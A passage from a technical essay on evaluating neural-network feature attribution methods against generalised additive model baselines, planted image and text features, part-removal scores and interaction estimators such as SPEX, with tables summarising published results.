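Leaving out a variable can make a fitted curve bend when the true relationship is straight. In *Model misspecification, measurement error, and apparent supralinearity* (2024), Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith of the consultancy NERA simulated deaths among a million people in 100 cities. In one set of simulations, only part of the particle pollution was toxic, and the logarithm of the risk of death rose linearly with the toxic part. They then fitted a survival model with a spline for total particles, as if nobody had measured the toxic part separately.

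Suppose the toxic share of particles falls steadily from 100% in the cleanest city, which has 5 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, to 50% in the dirtiest, which has 20. The amount of toxic particles is then 5 micrograms in the cleanest city, 9.4 in a city midway between the two, and 10 in the dirtiest. Risk rises steeply at first and then hardly at all, although each toxic microgram does the same harm. Glasgow and colleagues found that such differences in composition, or an unmeasured risk factor correlated with pollution, could make a straight-line effect look curved.

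A neural network trained on total particles would learn the same bend, and its SHAP values would match the spline. Both would correctly describe how deaths vary with total particles in these cities. But neither would show how deaths would change if a city removed some particles, because that depends on which ones it removed. A confidence band accounts only for sampling error, so a narrower band would not make the effect causal.

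In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted an EBM to data on deaths in intensive care. The predicted risk rises with systolic blood pressure but dips near 175, 200 and 225. They suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. If so, a valid band should contain the dips, but the dips would not show that a blood pressure of 176 is safer in itself than one of 174.

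Chang and colleagues also report a result that weakens this explanation. They generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve and fitted tree-based GAMs to them. The fitted curves still had a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, so some of the irregularities in the real data may come from the fitting algorithm rather than the doctors.

### GAMs that disagree

Different GAM algorithms can produce different curves from the same data. Chang and colleagues compared several on ten classification datasets and measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. The table shows the AUC, in percent, for four of the GAMs and for two kinds of model that can represent interactions.

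| Model | COMPAS (reoffending) | MIMIC-II (intensive care) | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 74.3 | 83.4 | 86.6 |
| Greedy EBM | 74.5 | 83.3 | 86.2 |
| Fused-lasso GAM | 74.2 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Spline GAM | 74.3 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| Random forest | 67.4 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| Boosted trees of depth 3 | 74.5 | 84.7 | 86.6 |

An ordinary EBM adds a tree for each feature in turn, while the greedy version always adds one for the feature that reduces the error most. The fused-lasso GAM penalises changes between neighbouring values, so its curves are flat with occasional jumps.

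On the COMPAS data, the accuracies of the four GAMs are within 0.3 points of each other, much less than the variation between repeated runs. But the spline GAM shows a strong effect of race, and the greedy EBM shows almost none. Chang and colleagues point out that a model that relies on a few strong features can pick up the effect of race through other features correlated with it. Length of stay also has no effect in the fused-lasso model but greatly increases the predicted risk in the spline model.

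A confidence band normally describes how one algorithm's estimate varies between samples. It doesn't account for the choice of algorithm, so two GAMs fitted by different algorithms could each have a narrow band that excludes the other's curve. A network's attribution for race might then pass the test against one GAM and fail it against the other.

In one case from the intensive-care data, the reason for the disagreement is fairly clear. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Healthier patients often had no measurement, and the dataset has the average, 332, in place of the missing values. The EBM and the fused-lasso GAM both show a sharp drop in risk at 332. The spline GAM is too smooth to represent the drop, and its curve is distorted between 300 and 600. If a network had learned the drop, an accurate attribution method would agree with the EBM and disagree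 with the spline.

Chang and colleagues tested which algorithm best recovers true curves. They fitted a GAM to real data, treated its curves as the truth, generated new outcomes from them and fitted all the algorithms to these outcomes. Each algorithm tended to do best on data from its own kind of GAM, so they scored each one by its worst result over five generating GAMs. In each test, the best algorithm got 100 and the worst got 0. The average scores were 54 for the fused-lasso GAM, 52 for boosted single-split trees, 38 for the EBM and 35 for the spline GAM.

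This affects the test proposed in the previous section, because its simulations use a smooth GAM's curves as the truth, which would give a spline GAM an unfair advantage. The tester should repeat the simulations with curves from a tree-based GAM and fit more than one kind of GAM to the real data. Where the fitted curves clearly differ, the network's attributions have no single reference.

### Applied comparisons with networks

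Studies that check a network's attributions against a GAM's confidence band on real data seem rare. Recent applied work mostly makes weaker comparisons.

One of these compares rankings. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* used logistic regression, which is a GAM with straight-line effects on the log-odds scale, and several neural networks. The same three features ranked highest by regression coefficient and by one network's SHAP values: two markers of inflammation and the protein albumin. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that the SHAP findings are robust, but two models can share their top three features and still disagree about the size or shape of every effect. The network was also a poor model to draw conclusions from. Logistic regression was the most accurate model overall, and the researchers chose this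 network because it was the only one of five that did not predict the same class for every case.

Agreement between two models can be misleading when one is trained on the other's errors. *A Two-Stage Interpretable Fault Diagnosis Approach for Bearings Based on EBM* fits an EBM, then trains a random forest to correct the EBM's errors. If the features with high SHAP scores in the forest are also important in the EBM, the researchers consider the diagnosis more reliable. But if the EBM had fully captured a feature's effect, the forest would have little left to learn from it. A high SHAP score in the forest may therefore mean that the EBM missed an interaction or part of the feature's curve.

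Other studies fit a GAM to the attributions themselves. *An Indoor Accessibility Assessment Framework Based on Multimodal Sensing* uses a random forest to predict how satisfied people with visual impairments are with a museum route, then fits a GAM curve to the forest's SHAP values for each important feature. For the number of collisions that visitors reported, the curve explains 98% of the variance in the SHAP values. That suggests the forest used this feature almost additively, but it isn't evidence that the curve shows the feature's true effect on satisfaction, because the GAM was not fitted to the visitors' ratings. The researchers sensibly call the turning points in their curves exploratory.

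A shaded area around a curve isn't always a confidence band. In *Vibration Characteristics of Alumina–Steel Axially Functionally Graded Fluid-Conveying Pipes*, the area around a network's partial dependence curve covers the middle 90% of the individual predictions at each value. The researchers state that it is not a confidence interval for the curve. Averaging over more rows would not make it narrower.

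*neuralGAM* (2025), a software package for neural additive models, provides 95% intervals. It computes them by making repeated predictions with random parts of each network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Its documentation compares the resulting curves with those of a spline-based additive model, and on real data it also includes an ordinary neural network. But it compares the ordinary network only on predictive accuracy and doesn't plot that network's attributions against the intervals, which would be the obvious next step.

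### Fitting the additive model to the network's outputs

A GAM distilled from a network estimates the effects the network learned instead of the effects in the data. Tan and colleagues distilled GAMs from networks trained on five real datasets. They also built additive models from the networks' partial dependence curves and from SHAP curves, made by averaging the SHAP values at each value of a feature. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual outcomes. The first two rows give the root mean squared error, where lower is better, and the others give the AUC in percent.

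| Dataset | Network | Distilled GAM | SHAP curves | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Loan risk scores | 1.91 | 2.35 | 5.10 | 4.31 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 94.06 | 90.75 | 88.98 | 82.78 |
| Pneumonia deaths | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.31 | 82.15 |
| FICO (credit) | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.36 | 79.47 |

On the bicycle data, no set of single-feature curves predicted nearly as well as the network. Adding pairwise interactions to the distilled GAM reduced its error from 0.98 to 0.60. The SHAP values for each case sum to the network's prediction, so their error of 0.37 was about the same as the network's. The averaged SHAP curves had a much larger error because averaging discards the differences between cases with the same feature value. A GAM fitted to the rental counts would have had the same limit, and the network's attributions could have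 been excellent without following the GAM's curves.

The distilled GAM was much more accurate than the other curves on the loan data. Tan and colleagues explain that distillation, unlike the other methods, fits its curves to match the network's predictions. In the example with 4x₁x₃, too, distillation would give the best additive approximation, while the SHAP and partial dependence curves would leave more of the variance unexplained.

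Distilled GAMs built from splines and from trees were almost equally accurate on all five datasets, and their curves tended to agree. One reason may be that a network's outputs contain no random noise for the algorithms to handle differently. The lack of noise also means that an ordinary confidence band makes little sense here. The distilled GAM fails to explain only the network's own interactions, which are the same every time, and the tester can generate as many predictions from the network as fitting the GAM requires.

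Distillation also allows a fairer comparison between a network and real data. In the example, a GAM fitted to the outcomes approaches a curve of 1.6(x² − 1), and so does a GAM distilled from a network that has learned the function perfectly. The spurious curve appears in both, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other, provided both GAMs are fitted with the same algorithm on the same rows. The comparison shows only whether the network and the data have the same additive approximation, so the attribution method still needs a separate check against the network.

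### The best case for design C

Design C works best when interactions are weak, the GAM is as accurate as the network on held-out data, and the features are only weakly dependent.

The tester can use the network's SHAP values to check for interactions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a feature's interventional SHAP values vary among cases with the same value of that feature. It proves that if the average variance is at most ε for each of d features, an additive function can approximate the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The function's curve for each feature gives the average SHAP value at each value of that feature.

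For the term 4x₁x₃ with a correlation of 0.5, the average variance is 3 for each feature, so the bound is 2² × 3 = 12, while the actual mean squared error is 9. The bound becomes very strict with many features. With ten, guaranteeing a typical error of at most half a grade point would require the SHAP values for each feature to have a standard deviation of only 0.05 points around their curve. It is more practical to add up the average SHAP curves and measure how far the total is from the network's predictions.

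The check has to include every feature. Günther and colleagues describe a patient whose predicted risk of heart disease seemed, from a plot of SHAP values, to rise with age. When they varied only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. Changing age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which a plot for age alone does not show. They recommend also varying the feature for each similar patient and plotting the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the two are far apart, the SHAP curve does not describe how the prediction changes.

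Such checks can only find interactions that the network has learned. A network that missed a real interaction would look additive, which is one reason to compare its held-out accuracy with that of other flexible models. On the intensive-care data in the table above, the random forest's AUC was 2.6 points higher than the EBM's, which suggests that the additive models missed something. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a model must predict well to support conclusions about the world, even if all its parts are meaningful.

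Equal accuracy is still weak evidence of additivity. Suppose the noise in pupils' grades has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the GAM misses an interaction with a standard deviation of half a point. Its root mean squared error would be 3.04 instead of 3.00, a difference that is hard to detect in a small test set. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the curves have the right shape. On the pneumonia data, Tan and colleagues distilled the network into both a GAM and a sparse linear model, and the AUCs were 82.24 and 82.06, so predictive accuracy hardly distinguished between curved and straight effects.

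Weak dependence between features limits the error from any remaining interactions. With a correlation of 0.1, the interaction 4x₁x₃ adds a spurious curve of 0.4(x² − 1), which reaches 1.2 at x = 2. If the interaction is also ten times weaker, the curve reaches only 0.12. Weak dependence also makes it less likely that different GAM algorithms will assign the same effect to different features. The tester should check for dependence by predicting each feature from the others with a flexible model, in both directions for each pair. Checking only correlations would not have detected the relationship between x and its absolute value, because their correlation is zero.

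## Images, text and other large inputs

Images and text rarely meet the conditions under which a GAM works best as a reference, because their features interact strongly and depend on one another. They also lack fixed columns like those in the school's records.

A GAM for 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits would need 784 curves, one for the brightness of each pixel. The pixel in row 14, column 14 may lie on the middle stroke of an 8 in one image and in the hole of a 0 in the next. Shifting the 8 three pixels to the left changes the values of many pixels but not the digit. Word positions have the same problem, because a GAM would have to learn the effect of "never" in third place separately from its effect in fourth place.

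The effect of a pixel also depends on its neighbours. Suppose two adjacent pixels are each bright half the time, independently, and an edge is present when exactly one of them is bright. The chance of an edge is 50% whether either pixel alone is bright or dark, so both of the GAM's component functions are flat. If the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, each pixel's correct Shapley value for an edge is +0.25. With enough data, the GAM's confidence bands would exclude both of these values.

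Adding interactions to the GAM quickly becomes impractical. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels, 80,007,984 triples, and 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible subsets in total.

The theory behind the bands also no longer applies. With 784 features and accurate smoothers, the distinctness condition for Algorithm 2 of Fang and colleagues would rule out any two pixels with a correlation above 1/783, or about 0.0013. Neighbouring pixels are usually far more strongly correlated.

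Researchers have therefore tested attributions on images and text without a GAM, mostly by adding features whose role they know.

### Features planted in images

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 10 kinds of object, 10 kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. On images without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The objects therefore matter more to the object network's predictions than to the scene network's.

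Their three measures use this knowledge in different ways:

- *Model contrast* is the average attribution of the object's pixels in the object network minus the average in the scene network. The best methods were GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, and TCAV, which scores a whole concept such as "dog" instead of single pixels.
- *Input dependence* is the share of images in which the scene network's attributions are lower for the pasted object than for the scenery it covers. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best.
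- *Input independence* uses a dog-like patch that Yang and Kim optimised to leave the network's output almost unchanged. It is the share of images in which the patch changes the region's average attribution by less than 10%. Most methods other than GradCAM and the plain gradient gave the patch much more credit than the original region in over 80% of images.

The last result is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it appears. Suppose the dog's ears add 2 to a class score and its tail subtracts 2. The patch has no overall effect on the score, but +2 and −2 are the correct attributions. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so the region's average would rise and a correct method would fail the test.

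BAM also includes ten scene networks that differ in how many scene classes contained dogs during training. Removing the dogs cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only that class had dogs in training, but only from 95% to 93% when all ten classes did. GradCAM and TCAV followed this trend closely, while the other methods changed much less. This test establishes an order of importance but not the size of any effect, which a component function would provide.

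Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, used a stricter design that forces a network to rely on the planted feature. They took photographs of two bird species and replaced the labels with coin tosses, so the original photographs could not predict them. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network that guesses has less than one chance in 10⁴⁰ of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images, so a network that reaches it must be using the alteration.

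They trained 100 such networks, 70% of which exceeded 95% accuracy, and measured the share of the total absolute attribution that fell inside the region where the alteration could appear. They expected nearly 100%, even for unaltered images, because the absence of a watermark is also evidence. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in regions that made up 40% of the image on average. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent.

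A correct method might also fall short of 100%. A 224-by-224 image has about 30,000 pixels outside a region of that size. If the region contributes 5 to the network's score and each outside pixel contributes +0.0001 or −0.0001, the outside contributions roughly cancel. But their absolute values add up to 3, so the region's share is 5/8, or 63%. A highly accurate network can have thousands of these tiny background contributions, even though its accuracy rules out a large influence from the background.

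In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept some of the original labels, so the birds themselves were partly informative. If 80% of labels stay the same and the network is perfect, the alteration's Shapley value is at least 70% of the total. SHAP's attributions followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations. However, the expected Shapley values divide the network's accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides the score for one image, so the two need not match.

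Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used planted features to check the evaluation metrics that people apply to ordinary photographs. They trained networks to about 99% accuracy on images of filled and empty geometric shapes, placed on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class, and used each shape's pixels as the answer key. Average Drop, a popular metric that measures how much confidence the network loses when it is given only the highlighted parts, agreed least with this key. A map that highlights every pixel gets a perfect Average Drop score. However, a network can recognise an empty circle partly by the background visible inside it, so a map that highlights the interior is not necessarily wrong, even if it disagrees with the key.

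### Features planted in text

Zhou and colleagues applied their design to beer reviews. They labeled the reviews positive or negative at random, changed every article to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, and trained a network with an attention mechanism, which weights the words before combining them. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

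One possible reason is that a layer before the attention step mixes information from the whole sentence into the representation of each word. The weight on "beer" can therefore carry information about the "the" before it, so attention weights may not show which words the network used.

*Rationale models*, which select some words and classify the review from those alone, did better. They selected the articles almost perfectly in nearly every setting. But when the articles were informative in only one half of each review, the models sometimes selected articles from the other half.

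Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test by Bastings and colleagues. It inserts known words into texts as shortcuts, checks that the trained model uses them, and then checks whether attribution methods rank them near the top. The second step establishes model truth, which human annotations of the important words cannot do because a model may reach the same answer from different words.

### Removing parts of an image

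Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid planting a feature by removing parts of the input. Their answer key for part j is

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the trained network's output. Their images come from FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with six removable parts: beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. Its training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce an image unlike anything the network has seen.

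Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes in 47 classes. They also turned each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point along its outline. Removing a wing then changes a stretch of the series. The table shows the average similarity to the answer key for nine methods, where the maximum is 1. The last column shows results from the three-feature test described earlier, where the key was almost exactly a gradient.

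| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

(RISE averages the network's output over many random masks, T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a series, and LORE fits a simple model around the input.)

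On the silhouettes, the similarities for the three gradient-based methods had standard deviations of about 0.43 across images. A measure between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.38 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.485, so most similarities must have been close to 0 or 1, and few images had a similarity near the average.

The ranking also depended on the measure. When Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested how well the scores separated important pixels from random ones, LIME reached 0.93 and integrated gradients 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. They point out that LIME first divides the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background.

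Kernel SHAP's near-zero result on the time series probably has several causes. It treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, while the answer key scores whole parts of the bird. With so many features, it could also test only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets.

The removal score itself involves a choice. Suppose a network adds 2 to a bird's class score if only the beak is visible, 1 if only the tail is visible, and 2 if both are visible.

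| Part | Removal score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2 − 1 = 1 | ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 1) = 1.5 |
| Tail | 2 − 2 = 0 | ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0.5 |

The separate effects are 2 and 1, and the interaction is −1. Removal includes the whole interaction in each part's score, so the scores add up to 1 although the two parts together contribute 2. Shapley values divide the interaction equally between the parts, as follows from Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem.

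After rescaling to a total of 1, the removal scores are 1 and 0, and the Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25. Exact Shapley values would have a similarity of only 0.75 to this answer key. The two definitions agree whenever the parts do not interact, so a tester could first measure interactions by removing parts in pairs. With six parts, that takes only 15 more evaluations per image.

### Language models with a known answer

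Large language models pose a harder problem because nobody chose the features they use. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which a single example determines which rule is correct. A prompt might show that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling the number of letters. One further example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model must then apply the rule to "i".

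The researchers fine-tuned six models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the tasks. They gave the models 360 questions for each type of task and counted only correct answers. An attribution method succeeded if it ranked the decisive example first or, in a more lenient version, among the top two.

Removing each example in turn worked best overall. Ye and colleagues call this "somewhat obvious", since the task becomes unsolvable without the decisive example. Gradient size often did better than integrated gradients or attention weights. No method was reliable across all tasks and models, and some failed frequently even when the model only had to look up a value given earlier in the prompt. Gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models, which is a concern because today's leading models are much larger than the ones tested.

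How a method divides interactions matters less in this test than in the removal test on bird parts. Suppose a prompt has ten examples, and the model's output favors the right rule only if the prompt includes the decisive example and at least one other. The decisive example has a removal score of 1 and a Shapley value of 0.9. Each of the other nine has a removal score of 0 and a Shapley value of about 0.01. Both definitions rank the decisive example first, so missing it is a fault in the method under either one.

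Other answer keys for language models are weaker. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses a grammar parser to mark the correct words automatically and finds that the quality of explanations differs between model families. The parser makes some mistakes, but more fundamentally, it analyses the sentence, not the model, so one family may score lower because its models rely on words the parser didn't mark.

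*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares how several methods score repeated names in a sentence and states that this comparison has no ground truth. All the methods detected some of the expected suppression of a repeated name, but their agreement does not show that their scores are the right size.

### Interactions among hundreds of inputs

If each word in a text is either present or masked, a network's output for that text can be written as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores and miss the double negative.

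Invented sentiment scores show how to separate the pair from its parts. Suppose the score is +3 with both words, −3 without "never", −1 without "fails" and +1 without either. The interaction in SPEX is a *Fourier coefficient*, which for two words is

¼ × [f(both) − f("never" only) − f("fails" only) + f(neither)] = ¼ × (3 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 2

The coefficient for "never" alone has a size of 1, and the coefficient for "fails" alone is 0. Each term's squared coefficient is the variance it explains across the four versions, so the pair explains 4/5 of the total and the best additive explanation only 1/5.

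A text of 100 words contains more than 75 million groups of five words, too many for any method to test them all. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses the masks with an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications, so that each large coefficient produces a pattern that identifies its words. SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 words and works for up to about 1,000 inputs.

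Kang and colleagues report that SPEX predicted the model's output on randomly masked texts up to about 20% better than methods that score single words. On questions that require several sentences from encyclopaedia articles, it also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. This is encouraging, but people marked the sentences a reader needs, which are not necessarily the ones the model used. SPEX can fail when the model's output is not dominated by a few interactions.

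Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words has a strong interaction, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the outputs for masked texts and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set. As the number of runs grew, ProxySPEX kept improving, while a sparse linear model, which has no interactions, stopped improving.

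In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, ProxySHAP, against exact answers. For up to 25 inputs, they could evaluate every subset, up to 33.6 million in total. For larger inputs, they used models whose structure allows an exact calculation, and artificial functions built from known interactions. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier methods, often by orders of magnitude. No exact answers were available for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions.

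ProxySHAP can correct the trees' errors by estimating what they missed. The bound on that estimate's variance grows with n^(k−1) divided by the number of evaluations, where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the interaction. For three-pixel interactions in a 784-pixel image, n^(k−1) is 784², or 614,656, so the correction would need many more evaluations than that. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

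These methods in effect fit a separate additive model, with interactions, to each text or image. A tester can estimate that model's accuracy on new random masks and reduce the sampling error by running the network more times. However, the model describes only how the network responds to masking. Hiding words in a different way could give different interactions, and neither set would have confidence bands for effects in the data.

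### Repairs for an additive benchmark

An additive model can serve as a reference even when there are many inputs. A gene's activity, for example, has the same meaning in every cell, so it makes sense to fit one curve per gene. The simultaneous bands for sparse additive models could apply if few genes matter and the true effects are additive.

Existing tests on gene data use a different kind of ground truth. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) simulated gene activity from a known regulatory network in *Causal Integrated Gradients* and checked whether attributions recovered the regulators that drive the other genes. Their method did best, but it can assign importance to a regulator that the model does not use directly, because it also counts effects that pass through other genes.

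One option for images and text is to fit the additive model to *concepts* with a fixed meaning, such as the length of a bird's beak or the politeness of a letter. With ten concepts in place of thousands of pixels, the theory of the bands applies again, provided that the effects of the concepts are additive. However, someone has to measure the concepts, and measurement errors can bias the estimated effects. If politeness has a variance of 1 and its ratings have independent errors with a variance of 0.25, the estimate of a true slope of 1 averages 0.8, and more data would only narrow the band around 0.8.

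A network's pixel scores cannot be added up to give the effect of beak length, because the same pixels also show the beak's shape. *LIBERTy* (2026) shows a way around this for text. It generates texts from a fully specified causal process, changes one concept while following the same process, and records how the tested model's prediction changes. A tester could plot these changes as a curve and compare it with a concept GAM. The curve would include the effect of any other wording that changes with the concept.

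Another fix is to add *pairwise terms*. Restricting them to pixels that touch horizontally or vertically reduces the 306,936 pairs in a digit image to 1,512. With ten brightness levels per pixel, each pair has 100 cells, so a simultaneous band must cover 151,200 values. The Bonferroni correction would extend each interval 5.1 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, which is wide but possibly still useful.

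Estimation and bias are the greater difficulties. Most pixels in such images are nearly black or nearly white, so many of the 100 cells are almost empty. Fang and colleagues' EBM theorem covers only single-feature functions. Choosing the pairs from the same data would also invalidate ordinary confidence intervals. Even valid intervals would describe an approximation, because no sum over neighbouring pairs can represent the loop of a 9. Pairwise terms work better in design A, where the tester builds them into the network. Carmichael and Scheirer's digit network was built this way, and SHAP had a small error on it.

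The third repair is to *plant an additive part* in an otherwise ordinary task. Adding a known function to a trained network's output would achieve little, because under any method that satisfies linearity, the attributions change by the attribution of the added function, whatever the rest of the network computes.

Planting the effect in the data would be more informative. Suppose a network estimates wingspan in centimetres from photographs of birds. The tester adds a grey strip of random brightness b, between 0 and 1, to the margin of each photograph, adds 3b² to the recorded wingspan and trains the network on the result. The centred effect is 3b² − 1, or +1.43 at a brightness of 0.9. None of the studies above includes this test, which extends the on-or-off alterations of Zhou and colleagues to a whole curve.

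The brightness is random, so it is independent of everything in the photograph. A GAM can use it as the only feature and treat the birds' natural variation as noise. The model is then additive by design and concurvity is impossible, so the band's guarantee holds much better than it would with natural features, although smoothing bias remains. If the birds' wingspans have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, dividing 10,000 photographs evenly into ten brightness ranges would give each range's average a margin of error of about 0.6 centimetres.

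The network's partial dependence on the strip's brightness gives the effect the network learned. Treating the strip as a single feature gives an attribution curve to compare with that effect. We then have all four curves from the earlier breakdown of the gap: the true effect, the GAM's estimate, the network's effect and the attribution.

The drawback of this design is that its guarantee doesn't cover the features people care about, such as beaks and wings. It applies only to the grey strip, which has a fixed position and no interactions in the data. The results of Zhou and colleagues varied considerably between watermarks, blurring and changes of colour, so success on the strip would be weak evidence of success on a beak.
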